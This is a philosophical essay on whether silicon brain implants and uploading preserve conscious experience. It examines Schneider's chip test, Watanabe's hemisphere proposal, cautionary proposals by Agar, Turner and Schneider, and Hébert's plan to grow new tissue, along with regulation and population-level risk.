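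Mandik suggests that believing we survive uploading could give people an advantage even if the belief is false. Someone who believes it will store backups of herself in many places. When one is started up, it will behave as she did and make more backups. Someone who doubts it will stay in one body, so a single accident can kill her. Mandik doesn't assume that the backups have real beliefs, only "quasi-beliefs", which affect behaviour as the original person's beliefs did. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to destroy all life on Earth. The people who have kept their biological bodies refuse a last chance to upload because they don't regard it as survival, and they die out.

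The refusers in that story, like the dying patient, have almost nothing to lose, so refusing makes sense only if they think uploading has practically no chance of working. In ordinary circumstances, the spread of a belief is a poor reason for a healthy person to act on it, because backups without conscious experience could spread it just as well. The result might be something like Bostrom's prosperous society in which nobody is conscious to enjoy the prosperity.

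Mandik replies that people reasonably care about things that outlast them, such as their children, their writings and the success of a team they support. A person might care about her uploads in the same way. If she valued an unconscious successor at 0.2 instead of 0, the required V at p = 0.8 would fall from 1.25 to 1.2. The effect is small unless she values such a successor nearly as much as her own life.

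The competition he describes could also make the bet worse over time. Uploads would need storage space, and those who thought a cruder copy was good enough could fit more backups into the same space. Mandik cites an estimate by Moravec of 10¹⁵ bits for a human brain, and one by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt of a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, for a record of someone's personality, memories and beliefs. The space for one of Moravec's copies would hold 125 of Rothblatt's. If the cruder copies were less likely to be conscious, the people with the most backups would also be taking the greatest risk.

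## Testing whether a replacement part supports consciousness

Uploading would be much less risky if people could find out beforehand whether silicon supports experience. Susan Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which a living patient tries one chip at a time and reports whether she has lost any of her experience.

### How the chip test works

*Artificial You*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Schneider's 2019 book, describes a patient with a tumour in a part of the brain that seems to be responsible for consciousness. She stays awake while a chip takes over from the failing tissue.

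1. Her doctors choose a small region that contributes to one kind of experience, such as sight in the upper left of her visual field.
2. They suppress the tissue there and switch on a chip that does its work, leaving the rest of her brain alone.
3. Ruth attends to her experience and says whether anything has gone or faded.
4. If she reports a loss, they stop. If not, they move on to another region.

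*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains that Schneider trusts a patient's word after one small part of the brain is replaced, because that replacement is unlikely to destroy the person's intelligence or consciousness. If part of the visual field went blank, the patient would probably notice. Schneider would not take the word of someone whose whole brain was silicon.

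In a video about the ideas in her book *Artificial You*, Schneider explains that a person's report of no change after the replacement would be a reason to think that microchips can be the right material for consciousness. It would not show that every machine made of them is conscious, because a machine might have nothing like human attention or working memory. In a reply to Schwitzgebel, Schneider (2016) adds that the test must use the same material and chip design as the machine in question.

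Schneider would conclude little from a single reported loss, since the chip might just be badly made. But if engineers tried for ten years, with silicon, carbon nanotubes and anything else they could think of, and patients still reported deficits, she would count that as strong evidence against consciousness in machines built from those materials. She suggests in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) that the only chip that works might be one made from living neurons. A reader of her reply to Schwitzgebel objected that a chip might have experiences of its own that never become part of the patient's, and Schwitzgebel agreed.

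A report of no change would be inconclusive too. Some higher-order theories suggest that Ruth's visual cortex may only supply signals that other regions turn into experience, as the retina does. If so, she would go on seeing with a chip in her visual cortex even if silicon could not support experience. To rule this out, her doctors would need to know which tissue produces the experience, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

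### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel call their main objection the audience problem. People who already believe that silicon can support experience don't need the test, and people who doubt it have the same reason to doubt what Ruth says, since with an exact chip she would report no change whether or not the chip supported experience. Schwitzgebel later adapted this objection to the fading qualia argument.

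Replacing the brain slowly doesn't remove the doubt. Udell and Schwitzgebel note that people sometimes fall into an error more easily when they approach it gradually. And if Mogensen's holism is right, the early chips would leave Ruth's whole experience intact even if silicon could support none of it. Her first fifty reports could then all be correct without showing whether she would still be conscious after the last chip.

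Schneider accepts that someone could build a "sham qualia chip", which would make patients believe they had experiences they lacked. But she argues that this would take a large, deliberate effort, so researchers would know they were doing it. Schwitzgebel doubts that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. He seems to be right, because engineers could make one by accident just by copying the tissue's signals well. A patient with such a chip would pass every eye test and sincerely tell a regulator that she could see, even though she had no visual experience.

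### Complaints and silence

A better reply is that real chips probably won't be exact copies. Schneider thinks they might be faster than the tissue, or much cruder. In that case, we can't be sure what Ruth will say, and she might complain, as Schneider and Mandik suggest.

If a patient with a visual chip complained that she could no longer see, her complaint would show that the chip did something different from the tissue it replaced, because an exact copy would have left her reports unchanged. It would not show whether the chip's material or its engineering was at fault. Even if she passed every vision test while insisting that she saw nothing, as the blindsight patient DB did in his blind field, the chip's signals might not be reaching the regions that share information across the brain.

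A lack of complaints from patients would be even weaker evidence that the chip supports experience, because engineers would keep revising it until the complaints stopped. Those revisions would remove any fault that affected what patients said, whether or not the chip supported experience. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers would eventually stop the complaints with a probability of 95 percent if silicon can support experience and 90 percent if it can't. Someone who began 50 percent confident that it can should fall to about 33 percent if the engineers failed, but rise only to about 51 percent if they succeeded. If the chip exactly copied the function of the part it replaced, patients would say the same things either way, so the person's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

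Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could still help check how a brain works at a level between single neurons and outward behaviour. An upload made all at once might talk like Ruth but be organised quite differently inside. Replacing one region at a time would expose many such differences, since each chip would have to work with its living neighbours. They suggest supporters of integrated information theory might use the test this way. But a circuit without loops can send the same signals as one with loops, so those supporters would also have to look inside each chip.

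### Agar's multiplication implant

In Agar's version of the test, neuroscientists remove all the parts of a person's brain that do calculations and preserve them so that they can put them back later. An implant then does the calculations, using methods similar to those people use. The experimenters ask the person to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels any different.

Agar doubts that the person would notice a difference, even if Searle is right about machines. There may be no special experience of multiplying. People are aware of arriving at the answer, 25, and getting ready to say it, and they would be aware of this wherever the answer came from. Arithmetic is therefore a poor choice for the test. Sight and pain plainly involve experiences that could be lost, although the audience problem would remain.

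His comparison with an Alzheimer's patient and her electronic assistant suggests how a larger loss could also go unnoticed. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice they have lost a skill only when they fail at something they used to do easily, and a perfect assistant would prevent those failures.

The comparison works better for abilities than for experience. A doctor could reveal the patient's memory loss by sending the assistant away. Switching off the arithmetic implant would leave its owner unable to do sums, but that would only confirm that the implant had been doing them. It would not show whether the implant's calculations had involved conscious thought.

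### Joining a machine to a living hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes testing whether a machine is conscious by using it to replace one hemisphere of a person's brain. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field. In the test, which OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020) outlines, the person reports whether they still see the two halves as a unified whole. If they do, Watanabe concludes that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness has joined with that of the living hemisphere.

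Surgeons would cut the three bundles of nerve fibres that connect the hemispheres, the largest being the corpus callosum, and insert a two-sided sheet of electrodes. The University of Tokyo lab plans to coat the sheet with biological tissue so that the cut fibres grow onto it and the machine can exchange signals with them. The work is still theoretical, according to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*.

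Watanabe took the idea from Roger Sperry's research on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connection between the hemispheres. He reads Sperry as showing that these patients have two independent streams of consciousness. He assumes that even in an intact brain, each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the view, which he calls "master-master". If so, the living hemisphere could not create the missing half of the view from the machine's signals, whereas living cortex does create experience from the signals of an ordinary visual implant. If the person experienced the missing half, the machine must therefore have produced that experience.

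Later findings weaken this assumption. *Split brain* (2017) describes two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As expected, they could not compare objects across the two halves of the visual field. But they did not always follow the textbook rule that such patients can respond to objects on the left only with the left hand, and to objects on the right only with the right hand or in words. If a hemisphere can get some information about the other hemisphere's half of the visual field without the corpus callosum, a person joined to a machine might be aware of things on the machine's side without the machine experiencing anything.

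Even if Watanabe is right about the hemispheres, his test still has the audience problem. Suppose the machine replaces Ruth's right hemisphere, and her living left hemisphere produces her speech. If the machine sends the signals that her right hemisphere would have sent, the left hemisphere will respond as it always did, and she will say that she sees the whole scene. *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024) describes the test as "seeing for ourselves", but Ruth's private conviction that she sees the whole scene would depend on the same signals as her speech.

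An earlier talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014), proposes a result that those signals could not explain. Watanabe argues that if the machine is conscious, some pairs of objects on its side should look different to the person even though the machine sends the same signals for both. Suppose the objects are a red cherry and a slightly darker one. Ruth's left hemisphere receives the same input for each, so under ordinary physics it can't respond differently to them, and she can't say that they look different.

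Watanabe accepts that this result would violate the known laws of physics. He thinks it probably happens in everyone, because people see and describe a unified scene although their hemispheres don't exchange all their visual information. This is weak evidence, because the hemisphere that speaks could lack many details without noticing. He explains the result by proposing that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in brain activity that spread through both hemispheres and that nobody could decode. But if fluctuations from the machine change what Ruth's living neurons do, they are physical signals, decodable or not, and a sceptic can say that the machine sends them without feeling anything.

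He also describes a more practical experiment on animals. Researchers would replace the connection between two living hemispheres with an artificial one that could filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match objects across its visual field only when the fluctuations got through, they would probably matter for combining the two halves of the scene. But both hemispheres would be alive, so the experiment couldn't show whether silicon supports consciousness.

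### Restoring the tissue

Ruth might feel safer if she could use a chip for a day, return to her own tissue and see what she remembered. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *How to Accidentally Become a Zombie Robot*, imagines a shop that offers this kind of trial for uploading a whole mind. The staff sedate a customer, scan her brain and run the upload in a robot body, which announces that it is conscious. They pause the robot, add memories of what it did to her brain and wake her. She remembers being conscious in the robot and asks to upload permanently.

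Her memories don't justify this, because the staff could have given her the same ones even if the robot had felt nothing. In another version, the shop saves money by never running the robot. It predicts what the upload would have done and installs memories of that, and she wakes up just as convinced. Schwitzgebel thinks it would take a lot of "philosophical fortitude" to stay sceptical after many such trials, so more trials could make people more confident without making them any safer.

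With a chip, the same problem arises even if nobody tampers with Ruth's memory. Suppose her doctors silence her visual cortex for a day while a chip does exactly the same work. When she looks at a cherry, her living hippocampus receives the same signals her own cortex would have sent, so it stores the same record. The next day, with her cortex restored, she recalls the cherry. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right that people recall what they saw by reusing the same visual mechanisms, her living cortex now produces the red she recalls. She would remember a vivid red cherry even if she had experienced no colour when she looked at it.

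A gap in her memory would be hard to interpret too. Her silenced cortex would have learned nothing that day, so she might lose a visual skill she had practised with the chip, even if she had seen well at the time. People can also be conscious without remembering it later, as some patients are under light sedation.

In the comments on Schneider's reply, Schwitzgebel grants that her test may not depend on memory, because the patient checks for a loss while the chip is running. But he thinks much the same problem remains, because the patient's living tissue can respond only to the signals the chip sends it.

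### What could persuade a sceptic

The evidence that could change a sceptic's mind depends on what she thinks is special about living tissue. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish the view that living brains process information in ways machines can't from the view that machines could do all the same processing and still not be conscious. They argue that no experiment could support the second view, on which only the material matters. Their argument resembles the unfolding argument against integrated information theory.

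They argue that anyone who thinks the material itself matters for consciousness must always doubt a blind patient who reports seeing something through electrodes in the visual cortex. This goes too far, because such electrodes, like those in Fernández's trial, don't replace any cortex. The argument is much stronger for a chip that takes over the cortex's function.

A sceptic who thinks that living brains process information in a special way could learn from experiments. She would have to name a feature, show that only living things can have it, and show that consciousness comes and goes with it. Klatzmann and Doerig don't think anyone has done all three for any feature. For example, researchers have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but have not shown that a machine couldn't do the same.

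Replacement chips could help answer such questions. Suppose engineers made two versions of Ruth's chip, only one of which took part in the brain's electrical rhythms, and patients didn't know which version they had. If patients consistently reported faded sight with the chip that didn't take part and normal sight with the one that did, someone who shared Godfrey-Smith's suspicion about these rhythms would have evidence that the rhythms matter and that an artificial part can supply them.

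It would be more surprising if Ruth said she was going blind even though recordings showed the chip sending every known signal that the tissue used to send. Something the engineers had not measured would then have to be affecting her living neurons. Believers in organizational invariance would reasonably look for a missing signal, and until someone found it, they would have less reason to trust chips of that design.

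Reassuring reports could also be some evidence that the chip supports consciousness if nobody designed it to produce them. Schneider and her collaborator Edwin Turner use this idea in a test for AI systems. Developers prevent a system from learning what people say about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies, which Schneider and Turner think a system without experience would handle badly. Ruth's engineers could likewise design a chip only to help her reach for and recognise things. If she then described subtle visual illusions that her own cortex used to produce, imitation would be a poor explanation.

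Udell and Schwitzgebel object to the AI test on the grounds that some mechanical process will always explain the system's answers, and sceptics will suspect that this process doesn't involve consciousness. The same objection applies to Ruth's illusions. The illusions would reassure someone who worried that the chip worked in the wrong way, but not someone who worried about what it was made of. Klatzmann and Doerig call the worry about material "scientifically inert", though they accept that it could be correct. Ruth can't dismiss a danger just because no test would detect it, but she can ask what reason there is to believe in it.

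## Proposals for caution about brain enhancement

No available test would reassure someone who doubts that silicon can feel, so some philosophers propose that people decide in advance how far to let engineers change their brains. One proposal is to limit which parts of the brain to replace, another is to avoid replacing living tissue at all, and a third is to replace old tissue only with new living tissue.

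### Agar's stopping point

Agar argues against uploading but not against every implant. He expects people to want electronic substitutes for what he calls peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process visual information. But he thinks they should refuse to replace the parts responsible for the thinking they consider essential to their conscious experience, even if the substitutes clearly outperform neurons. He calls this "rational biological conservatism" and accepts that it would limit how intelligent people could become. He expects most people to see that going further would be a bad bet, so he doesn't propose a ban.

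Visual processing is hard to classify. On Lamme's theory, the early visual areas produce visual experience themselves, so they are not peripheral, but on some higher-order theories they might be. Ruth would have to know which theory was true to tell which side of Agar's line her visual cortex was on. A retinal implant is a much clearer case, because it leaves the whole visual cortex alive and working.

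### Which parts of the brain consciousness depends on

The number of neurons in a brain region is a poor guide to its importance for consciousness. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Feng Yu and colleagues (2015) described a 24-year-old woman who was born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech but was plainly conscious. An artificial cerebellum could therefore replace four-fifths of a person's neurons with little apparent risk to consciousness, while a much smaller implant in the cortex might endanger it.

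The thalamus seems far more important. This small structure deep in the brain relays most sensory signals to the cortex, and damage to its central part on both sides can put a person in a coma. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on a man who had been only minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. When they stimulated his central thalamus with electrodes, he became more alert and could name objects and eat by mouth.

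This evidence doesn't show what the thalamus contributes. It may help to produce experience, or it may only keep the cortex active. Damage to it would end consciousness in both cases, but replacing it with an artificial thalamus that sent the right signals would be dangerous only in the first. A surgeon could therefore know that a region is necessary for consciousness without knowing whether it has to be biological.

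Researchers also disagree about the cortex's role in consciousness. The neuroscientist Jean Hébert (2022), in *Could an old brain be made young again?*, treats the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, as the part of the brain that encodes consciousness. But Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support some consciousness without it. He described children born with almost no cortex who were awake, smiled and responded to familiar people. They couldn't report what they felt, so their behaviour could have other explanations.

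The essential parts may even change during a person's life. Hébert points out that when a benign tumour destroys a language area over several years, the patient can keep speaking because other areas of the cortex take over. In another case, surgeons removed a tumour the size of an orange from the frontal lobes of a man in his seventies, and his personality, planning and attention did not change. Agar's line might therefore have to be different for each patient, and it could move between operations. If Mogensen's holism is right, a line based on location is a mistake anyway, because the danger depends on how much of the tissue involved in experience is left.

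### Adding to the brain without replacing any of it

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, advise people not to replace any part of the brain, which avoids the problem of finding the parts essential to consciousness. They want AI devices to supplement intact brain tissue without destroying it or taking over its functions.

Turner and Schneider advise caution mainly because of uncertainty about personal identity. On one view, a person is her body and brain, so replacing too much of the brain would end her life. On another, she survives through her memories, beliefs and personality, which a chip might preserve. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul would have to ask whether the soul stays with the altered brain. Someone who thinks the self is an illusion has no survival to worry about, and could decide based on what would reduce suffering. Turner and Schneider recommend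 "metaphysical humility", meaning that people shouldn't stake their lives on one of these views while the dispute continues. They consider the brain view plausible enough to be a reason for leaving brain tissue in place.

Under their rule, Ruth could have the first implant, which sends camera signals to her living visual cortex. She would have to refuse the system that recognises objects for her and leaves the cortex idle, even though it removes no tissue. This makes their proposal stricter than Agar's about vision. It is more permissive about intelligence, because it allows a device that adds to her reasoning as long as her own brain still does its share of the reasoning.

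Keeping the brain tissue offers less protection than it seems to. A passenger still has all her neurons. According to integrated information theory, a brain joined very closely to an AI system could stop being conscious in its own right without losing any cells. Turner and Schneider themselves warn that a large enough addition might end the person's existence, depending on what a person essentially is.

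They also want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to require that buyers be told about the identity dispute, as patients are told about a drug's medical risks. Their model is genetic testing, where many medical centres require patients to see a counsellor before the test and again when the result arrives. The first appointment would be easy to copy, but the second would be harder because there would be no result to discuss unless something like Schneider's chip test worked. Their proposed warning covers only identity. Since they say elsewhere in the chapter that chips might not preserve consciousness, it would make sense to warn buyers about that too.

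Schneider's personal advice is even more cautious. She told Horgan that if chips might be the wrong material for consciousness, people should be very careful about adding even one. She would prefer slow, biological enhancements, although she might try some chips if a brain tumour were about to kill her. She also objects to letting AI companies decide what minds should become. She compares relying on their ethics boards to leaving a fox to guard a henhouse, and wants a public debate that includes policymakers, researchers and young people.

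### Replacing old tissue with new tissue

Hébert's plan for reversing brain ageing would replace the whole neocortex with living tissue grown from the patient's own cells. Agar and Schneider would both advise against the plan if the new parts were electronic. Surgeons would first make the neurons in a small area sensitive to light, then silence them with a laser beam that slowly widened. The area's functions should move elsewhere in the brain, as they do when a tumour grows slowly. Surgeons would then replace the silent tissue with young tissue. Repeating this across the brain might take a couple of decades.

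If replacing brain tissue with new neurons worked, it would avoid most of the worries about silicon. The neurons would be alive, produce electrical rhythms and affect one another directly. The patient's reports would also be better evidence of consciousness than those of someone with a chip, because introspection is only known to work in living brains.

Replacing brain tissue with grafts of young neurons might not satisfy everyone who thinks a person is her brain. Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, so replacing them all would go well beyond the body's normal turnover. A badly organised graft could also disrupt experience, even though it was alive. The method offers little to someone who wants to keep up with AI, since young neurons are about as slow as old ones.

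The work is still at an early stage. In 2022 Hébert wrote that transplants lacked essential cell types and had a disorganised structure, although grafted neurons in the visual cortex of mice had begun to respond to visual stimuli. He now manages FRONT, a programme that the US health research agency ARPA-H launched in July 2025, according to HHS's *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (2025). ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* reports that the agency has chosen a team led by the company Sophrosyne Biosciences for five years of work in three phases. It quotes Hébert as saying that no existing technology can repair damaged neocortex and restore its function.

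The team will start with strokes that damage a limited part of the motor cortex. ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy* lists early talks with the Food and Drug Administration among its goals. These talks take place before a company applies to test a treatment in people. A separate programme would grow tissue for other regions, including the thalamus, brainstem and cerebellum, but ARPA-H's *BRAINS Exploratory Topic* describes the proposals as still under review.

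Animal results are more advanced. *Human cortical neurons rapidly generated by embryonic stem cell programming* follows an experiment in which the same team put human neurons into the brains of rats that had suffered strokes. Six months later, the neurons had connected with both hemispheres and the rats moved better. In September 2026, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford went much further by transplanting human tissue into mice engineered to lack almost all of their cortex. The tissue grew to fill the space and formed working connections with the brain and spinal cord, according to Scimex's *Mice implanted with lab-grown human brain tissue* (2026). Neither experiment shows that a person could keep her memories or her conscious experience while surgeons replaced her cortex.

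Enhancement could in principle use living tissue as well. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* proposes growing an extra hemisphere in the abdomen and connecting it to the brain with a cable of living nerve fibres. The new hemisphere would be made of the right material, but it would be unclear whether its experiences belonged to the patient or to somebody else.

### What official rules cover

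UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It applies to devices from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) lists the recommendation's aims as promoting well-being, avoiding harm, holding developers and users accountable, and protecting freedom of thought, which includes people's control over their own minds and bodies.

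The aim of control over one's mind applies directly to a passenger, who lacks it. The list does not include loss of consciousness. A regulator could treat that loss as a harm, but would first have to accept that it had happened to someone who denied it. A guide from UNESCO's national commissions mentions a person's "level of consciousness", but as something that data such as eye movements might reveal. That is a reason to protect the data, but it doesn't help determine whether an implant preserves experience.

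*Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021) amended Chile's constitution to require that science and technology serve people and respect their lives and their physical and mental integrity. Legislators must set conditions for using technology on people and give special protection to brain activity and information from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment.

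The amendment doesn't mention consciousness, but it might still restrict replacement, because a chip that replaces the visual cortex ends the brain activity there. A manufacturer could argue that the chip's activity is now part of the brain's. A court would then have to decide whether it is, a question Mogensen thinks has no definite answer.

### Whether caution is only a preference for the status quo

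People often prefer things as they are simply because they are used to them. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who opposes a change should ask whether they would welcome the opposite change. If they would oppose that too, they need to explain why the present situation is best.

In a country where everyone has had a silicon visual cortex since birth, surgeons might offer to replace it with living tissue. Someone whose only worry is that silicon might not support experience should advise people to accept, because living tissue is known to support it. This advice favours neurons whichever came first, so it passes the test for status quo bias. Someone worried about identity should advise people to refuse, because replacing a large part of any brain might end the person who has it. There is a reason for this advice to favour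 the status quo, since surviving means continuing to be whoever one already is.

Advocates of caution who use the test still need to weigh the disadvantages of refusing AI brain components, which differ greatly between a patient, a healthy worker and a whole population.

| Proposal | Stroke patient | Healthy worker | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agar's stopping point | A chip is acceptable, since the stroke has already destroyed the tissue | Chips for peripheral tasks only | The same limit, which people would observe out of self-interest |
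| Turner and Schneider's advice | A chip is acceptable if it spares the surviving tissue | Devices that add to intact tissue, with biological methods preferred | Compulsory warnings and a public debate |
| Grown tissue | A graft, once one exists | Little reason to operate on a healthy brain | Gradual renewal in old age, with little gain in speed |

Neither Agar nor Turner and Schneider discuss a stroke, so the entries for the patient apply their reasoning to him.

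### The stroke patient and the healthy worker

Suppose a stroke has destroyed the visual cortex on one side of a man's brain, and he can no longer see anything to his left. If a chip replaces the destroyed tissue but can't support experience, he will still have no experience of seeing on that side, but he may be able to avoid a car coming from the left. He would not lose any experience by accepting the chip. The main reasons to hesitate are the ordinary dangers of surgery, possible damage to the surviving tissue, and the chance that the chip would take up space a graft could use later.

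A stroke patient should still know what a graft or a chip would restore. Hébert expects that a graft would not bring back what the lost tissue had stored, because a stroke is too sudden for the tissue's functions to move elsewhere, but that the young tissue would help the patient relearn them. A chip might let him answer correctly about the left side of a room without consciously seeing it.

A healthy worker has much more to lose, and her reasons for taking the risk depend on what her colleagues do. If they have chips that make them more productive, she could lose a promotion or her job by refusing one. If she and all her colleagues get chips, she is no further ahead of them than before, and everyone has taken the risk. Schneider wants enhancement to be truly optional, but it isn't optional for someone who can't pay her rent without it, even if a counsellor warns her of the risk. A rule against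 requiring implants at work would help, though employers could still reward people with implants for their greater output.

For now, a person who refuses brain enhancement gives up little. They can already give work to an AI through a laptop, and if Zheng and Meister are right about how slowly people think and communicate, a direct connection would not speed them up much. That could change if engineers learned to enhance reasoning inside the brain. Refusing would then be a real sacrifice, and Agar's claim that most people would see refusal as the better bet would be less convincing.

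### A whole population

If one person loses consciousness after getting a brain chip, nobody else is affected. Suppose instead that all eight billion people get chips and each has a 1 percent chance of losing consciousness. If the risks are independent, about 80 million people will lose it. If the risk comes from one unknown fact, whether the chips can support experience, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will lose it and a 1 percent chance that everybody will. The average loss is 80 million people in both cases, but only the second could end all human experience.

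If the end of all human experience would be much worse than the sum of the individual losses, there is a reason to keep part of the population unchanged, even if the chips are worth the risk for each person. Making the chips from several materials would also help, as long as the materials didn't all fail for the same reason. None of the three proposals requires either measure. Agar relies on individual self-interest, which doesn't reflect how many other people have made the same choice. Warnings have the same weakness, because eight billion well-informed people could each accept a small risk and together create a very large one.

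A temporary halt would be useful only if researchers learned something in the meantime, and they would learn very little from years of customers reporting that they were satisfied. It would be safer to require that the original tissue stay alive and in use so that people could go back, but this would help only if they wanted to. If the chips had ended everyone's experience without changing their behaviour, the resulting duplicates would say they were happy with the chips and vote against removing them.
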